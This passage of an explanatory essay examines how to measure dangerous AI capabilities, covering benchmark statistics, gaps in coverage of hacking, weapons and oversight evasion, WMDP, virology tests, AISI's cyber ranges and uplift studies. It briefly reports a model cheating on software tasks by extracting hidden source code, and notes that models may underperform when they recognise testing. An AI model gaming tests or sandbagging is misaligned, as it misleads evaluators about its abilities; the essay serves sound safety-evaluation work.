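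The model sizes should also be close together. Eighteen models, each 1.5 times the size of the last, cover a thousandfold range. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to model size, training compute grows with the square of size, and all 18 models together need only 1.8 times as much compute as the largest alone. Training each of the 12 smallest models with 20 seeds instead of one would raise the total to about 2.1 times the compute of the largest. Twenty seeds are enough to reveal two well-separated clusters of similar size, but not to estimate the chance of success precisely. An observed success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points.

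The six largest models would still have one run each, so a jump that appears only among them could be luck. Resetting and retraining part of each finished model, as Zhao's team did with Qwen2.5, would check this with less compute than training each model again from scratch. But it would test how reliably a model relearns an ability it once had, which may be easier than learning it the first time.

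## What a broad collection can say about dangerous abilities

If an ability can appear between one model and the next, an older model's failures are poor evidence about what a newer one can do. Developers and governments still have to judge whether each new model could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and they rely partly on benchmark results. BIG-bench and Humanity's Last Exam are less useful for this than their size suggests.

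### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A model that breaks into a test network without help can break into that network. A model that fails may be unable to do it, or the tester may have given it poor tools, a confusing prompt or too little time. A little probability shows how much this matters:

odds after a success = odds before × h / c

odds after a failure = odds before × (1 − h) / (1 − c)

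These are the odds that the model has the ability. Here h is the probability that a model with the ability succeeds on the test, and c is the probability that a model without it appears to succeed.

Suppose a tester starts with a 50% probability that a model has an ability, the elicitation works half the time (h = 50%), and false successes are rare (c = 1%). One success raises the probability to 98%, but one failure lowers it only to 34%. With better elicitation (h = 95%), a failure would lower it to 5%. A success can also be weak evidence if guessing could produce it. On a four-option question, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so even with h at 95%, one correct answer raises the probability only to 79%.

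Leaked answers and cheating also increase c. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. A tester worried about hacking should count this as a success at hacking, even though it isn't a success at the programming task.

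Failures are informative only if h is high, which is hard to guarantee. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack. An attack on one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and five attempts would all fail 17% of the time. AISI let the leading models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and a tester with a lower limit might have cut off an attack that would have succeeded.

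Refusals can also look like failures. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of one model with different safeguards. Every version with the full public safeguards refused a task about evading biosecurity screening, while an early version without the outer layer of filters rarely refused. (OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time.) A tester who had only the public version would have recorded only failures, whatever the model could do. A model may also perform below its ability when it recognizes that it is being tested.

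### Why averages hide danger

Someone who wants to cause harm looks for the one thing the model can do that serves their purpose, rather than picking tasks at random.

On a benchmark with 204 equally weighted tasks, going from 0% to 100% on one task raises a model's average by half a point. The standard error of such an average was about 2 points in the earlier example, so nobody would notice the gain. The average can even fall. Suppose a new version of a model learns to break into a network but loses one point on each of the other 203 tasks. Its average drops by half a point, although it has become much more dangerous.

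Giving dangerous tasks more weight would make the change more visible, but good results on some tasks would still offset bad results on others in a weighted average. For this purpose, a list of the dangerous tasks the model completed at least once is more useful than any average.

### What 204 failures would prove

Suppose a model fails all 204 tasks in a collection. If the organizers had drawn the tasks at random from a domain, and the model could do a share p of the tasks in that domain, its chance of failing all 204 would be (1 − p)^204. This chance is 5% when p is about 1.5%, so under random sampling we could say with 95% confidence that the model can do at most about 1.5% of the domain. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of tasks.

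Even when the bound holds, it is not very reassuring. In a domain of 10,000 tasks, 1.5% is 150 tasks, and all of them could be dangerous. To show that a model can do fewer than one task in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 failures. The bound also assumes that a model succeeds at every task it can do. If elicitation works only half the time, the bound doubles to about 3%. If the tasks come in similar groups and count as only 82 independent ones, as in an earlier example, the bound rises from 1.5% to about 3.6%.

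The bound fails if the organizers left out the dangerous part of the domain. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 tasks involve hacking, the organizers accept none of them, and a model can do all 500 but nothing else. The model will fail every task in the collection, so the formula gives a limit of 1.5%, when the true share is 5%. Adding more tasks of the accepted kinds would push the limit even further below the true share.

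### What open calls leave out

Under the heading "Weaponization Restrictions", the Center for AI Safety told contributors to Humanity's Last Exam not to submit questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics, cyberweapons, or virology. Reviewers can't have applied this to all of chemistry and biology, since the exam includes both subjects. But the ban on virology had no exception for harmless questions, so a vaccine specialist would have had to write about something else.

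The most detailed count of what broad benchmarks cover comes from a study of European regulation. The EU has a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which lists capabilities and tendencies to consider when assessing severe risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies from this list. Some of the capabilities had very few questions:

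| Capability | BIG-bench Hard | Humanity's Last Exam | MMLU | Other three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | 0 | 2 | 29 | 0 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 0 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Acting autonomously | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doing AI research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All questions examined | 6,511 | 2,500 | 115,700 | 70,244 |

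The last three capabilities are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

The total makes the search look broader than it was. The study counts 115,700 questions for MMLU, but *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, lists roughly 14,000 test questions. The rest are presumably training and practice material. Prandi and colleagues also left out programming benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety, although programming is a large part of AI research. They left out confidential tests because they did not consider these part of public accountability.

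The model's sorting also has problems. Prandi and colleagues checked it against 597 questions that human experts had labeled and found good agreement overall. But only 48 of the 194,955 questions fell under hacking or weapons, so a random sample of 597 would probably contain none of them. The check therefore can't show how well the model recognizes such questions. The model also classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is hard to believe because the exam covers topics such as tombstone inscriptions and hummingbird tendons.

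The zeros are still plausible, because a written question with a short answer can hardly show whether a model would hide its actions from a supervisor. But they apply only to these six benchmarks, and later papers have generalized them too broadly. Caban, for example, describes the finding as covering "the entire public benchmark corpus".

Developers now report tests in several of these areas. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the company Reflection published in November with its first open model, has separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes tests of AI self-improvement, biology and cybersecurity. METR's tasks on AI research, described earlier, cover some of the same ground. Specialists built these tests to measure dangerous abilities, so they have narrowed the gap that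 Prandi and colleagues found without requiring changes to broad collections.

A broad score can still help decide when to test for dangerous abilities. Abilities tend to improve together, so a large rise in the average is a good reason to run these tests. But the average doesn't show which abilities have improved. SecureBio found mixed changes and no clear improvement in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results compared with earlier models, while the same family of models made a large advance in hacking.

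### Why dangerous questions are hard to crowdsource

To submit a good question about making a weapon, a contributor has to write down the correct answer. Publishing the benchmark would then make that answer available to anyone. Adversarial filtering would make this worse, because it would select the dangerous facts that experts know and current models don't. Those facts could then enter the training data of later models and help them gain the ability the benchmark was meant to detect.

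Questions about dangerous abilities are also harder to check. Organizers can let the public look for mistakes in an ordinary benchmark, but they can't ask strangers to verify a step in making a pathogen. An open call would also have to admit contributors whose intentions the organizers don't know.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial way around this. The questions in its Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous enough to withhold. Some cover earlier steps toward a hazard, some neighboring topics, and others a component that would be useless without the rest. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions after working out how a model might help an attacker. At least two experts from different organizations checked the quality of each question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts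 looked for sensitive information, and lawyers helped assess whether export controls allowed publication.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) was a closed collaboration of many people. It cost more than $200,000, or about $48 for each of the 4,157 questions in an early version. The conference version has 3,668 questions, of which 1,987 are about cybersecurity, 1,273 about biology and 408 about chemistry.

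### What expert-written questions measure

Li and colleagues tested their proxy against 122 biology questions that their experts had removed as too sensitive and the team had kept private. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. After the team used unlearning, a technique for removing chosen knowledge from a trained model, scores on both sets fell but remained similar. The result supports using safer questions in place of sensitive ones, although it comes from only two models, and the same project produced both sets of questions.

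For question sets like this, a low score can be more informative about danger than a high one. Li and colleagues reason that a model without the relevant knowledge probably can't help much with a weapon, while one with it may still be unable to put the steps together. This is compatible with the earlier asymmetry, because a correct answer is good evidence of knowledge when guessing is unlikely, but knowledge is only one requirement for causing harm.

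A low score has become harder to interpret, though, because researchers use WMDP to develop unlearning methods. The WMDP team's method reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. If a developer has trained a model to forget the topics in a public test, a low score on that test is weaker evidence about the model's knowledge of dangerous topics outside it. A user might also supply the missing facts from a textbook or a web search.

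The Virology Capabilities Test is harder and more practical. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about problems that arise in laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own fields. A model that scores 40% has beaten them by a wide margin, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to replace a virologist, because the experts presumably do their jobs well without being able to answer most of these questions. Their score is a useful comparison, but it isn't a threshold above which a model becomes dangerous.

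### Privately commissioned tasks

Developers can avoid some of these limits by paying for tasks that they never publish. Bounties and contracts both work, as long as the organizer can vet the contributors.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test built from 21 unpublished experimental results that OpenAI collected from seven academics. The model reads the background to an experiment and estimates the probability that the result supports a hypothesis. It can't have seen the answers in a published paper. But if each estimate were scored only as right or wrong, the standard error would be up to 11 percentage points, and results from the same academic may be alike. The need for privacy and expert time has kept this test much smaller than any open collection.

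In cybersecurity, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, which asks models to find unknown security flaws in real software and hardware:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A test with several difficulty levels can show progress before a model reaches the top level. These levels don't closely match what models find difficult, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The zeros on Elite are also weaker evidence of inability than they look. If there were ten Elite challenges, drawn at random from a larger set, a model that failed all ten could still be able to solve up to 26% of that set.

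### The network that one generation couldn't enter

A simulation tests more, because the model has to carry out the whole attack. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the hardest network AISI had built. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path put there for models to find, and its security controls were stronger. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

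GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, from the next generation, broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

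This kind of attack became possible within one model generation of Sol's failures, so those failures were a poor guide to how far off it was. The change may have been so sudden partly because a long attack is scored all or nothing, like the ten-token answers in the previous section. If an attack has 32 steps and allows no retries, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99.9% raises the share of completed attacks from 3% to 97%. Real agents can retry failed steps, but testers should still record how far a model gets. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones but averaged 16 of its 32 steps, an early warning that would not have shown up in a count of completed attacks.

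The test conditions favored the models in some ways. AISI switched off their safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. These conditions are reasons to be cautious about applying the results to real networks, but if Sol had the same advantages, they don't explain the difference between generations.

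GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of Zero Energy, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate on the task is at least 78%. Every run used the same network, so the results don't show how much the rate would vary between networks (Brennan's "problem of one").

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. A model qualifies for that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second condition. GPT-6 Astra's failure on Irregular's Elite challenges doesn't contradict the rating, because meeting one condition is enough.

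### Knowing and doing

Critics often object that question sets overstate danger, because knowing how to do something isn't the same as doing it. Zephyr-7B supports their point. It scored 65.5% on the biology questions and anyone could download it in 2024, but few people would think it capable of guiding a biological attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of actual risk. That estimate would also have to include how many people would try, how likely they would be to succeed without a model, and how much damage they could do.

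The objection is much weaker for hacking. An agent with a command line can act on what it knows, as one did on Zero Energy. In biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work, and a written protocol may leave out skills that people learn only through practice.

Researchers can measure this gap with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. In 2025, Active Site ran one with novices in a laboratory, and the models of the time did not make them more successful. One could conclude that the barrier is practical skill and that better models would make little difference.

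*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyzes the participants' conversations with the models and finds another cause. The models often gave incorrect advice, including the wrong materials and method. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. The lack of uplift was therefore at least partly the models' failure, and it is weak evidence about newer ones.

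This reanalysis also makes question sets more relevant than the objection implies. If wrong advice was one of the obstacles, a test of whether a model gives the right advice measures something that matters in the laboratory. Only another study with people could show whether novices would now succeed, because they could still fail for lack of practical skill.

Uplift studies have a similar asymmetry. If 5% of novices succeed without a model and 10% with one, a study with 100 people in each group would miss the difference about three times in four. Larger studies take more time and money, and the models may be out of date before the results appear. A practical compromise is to run a quick test of new models on the questions participants asked in the last study, and to repeat the laboratory work when the advice has clearly improved.
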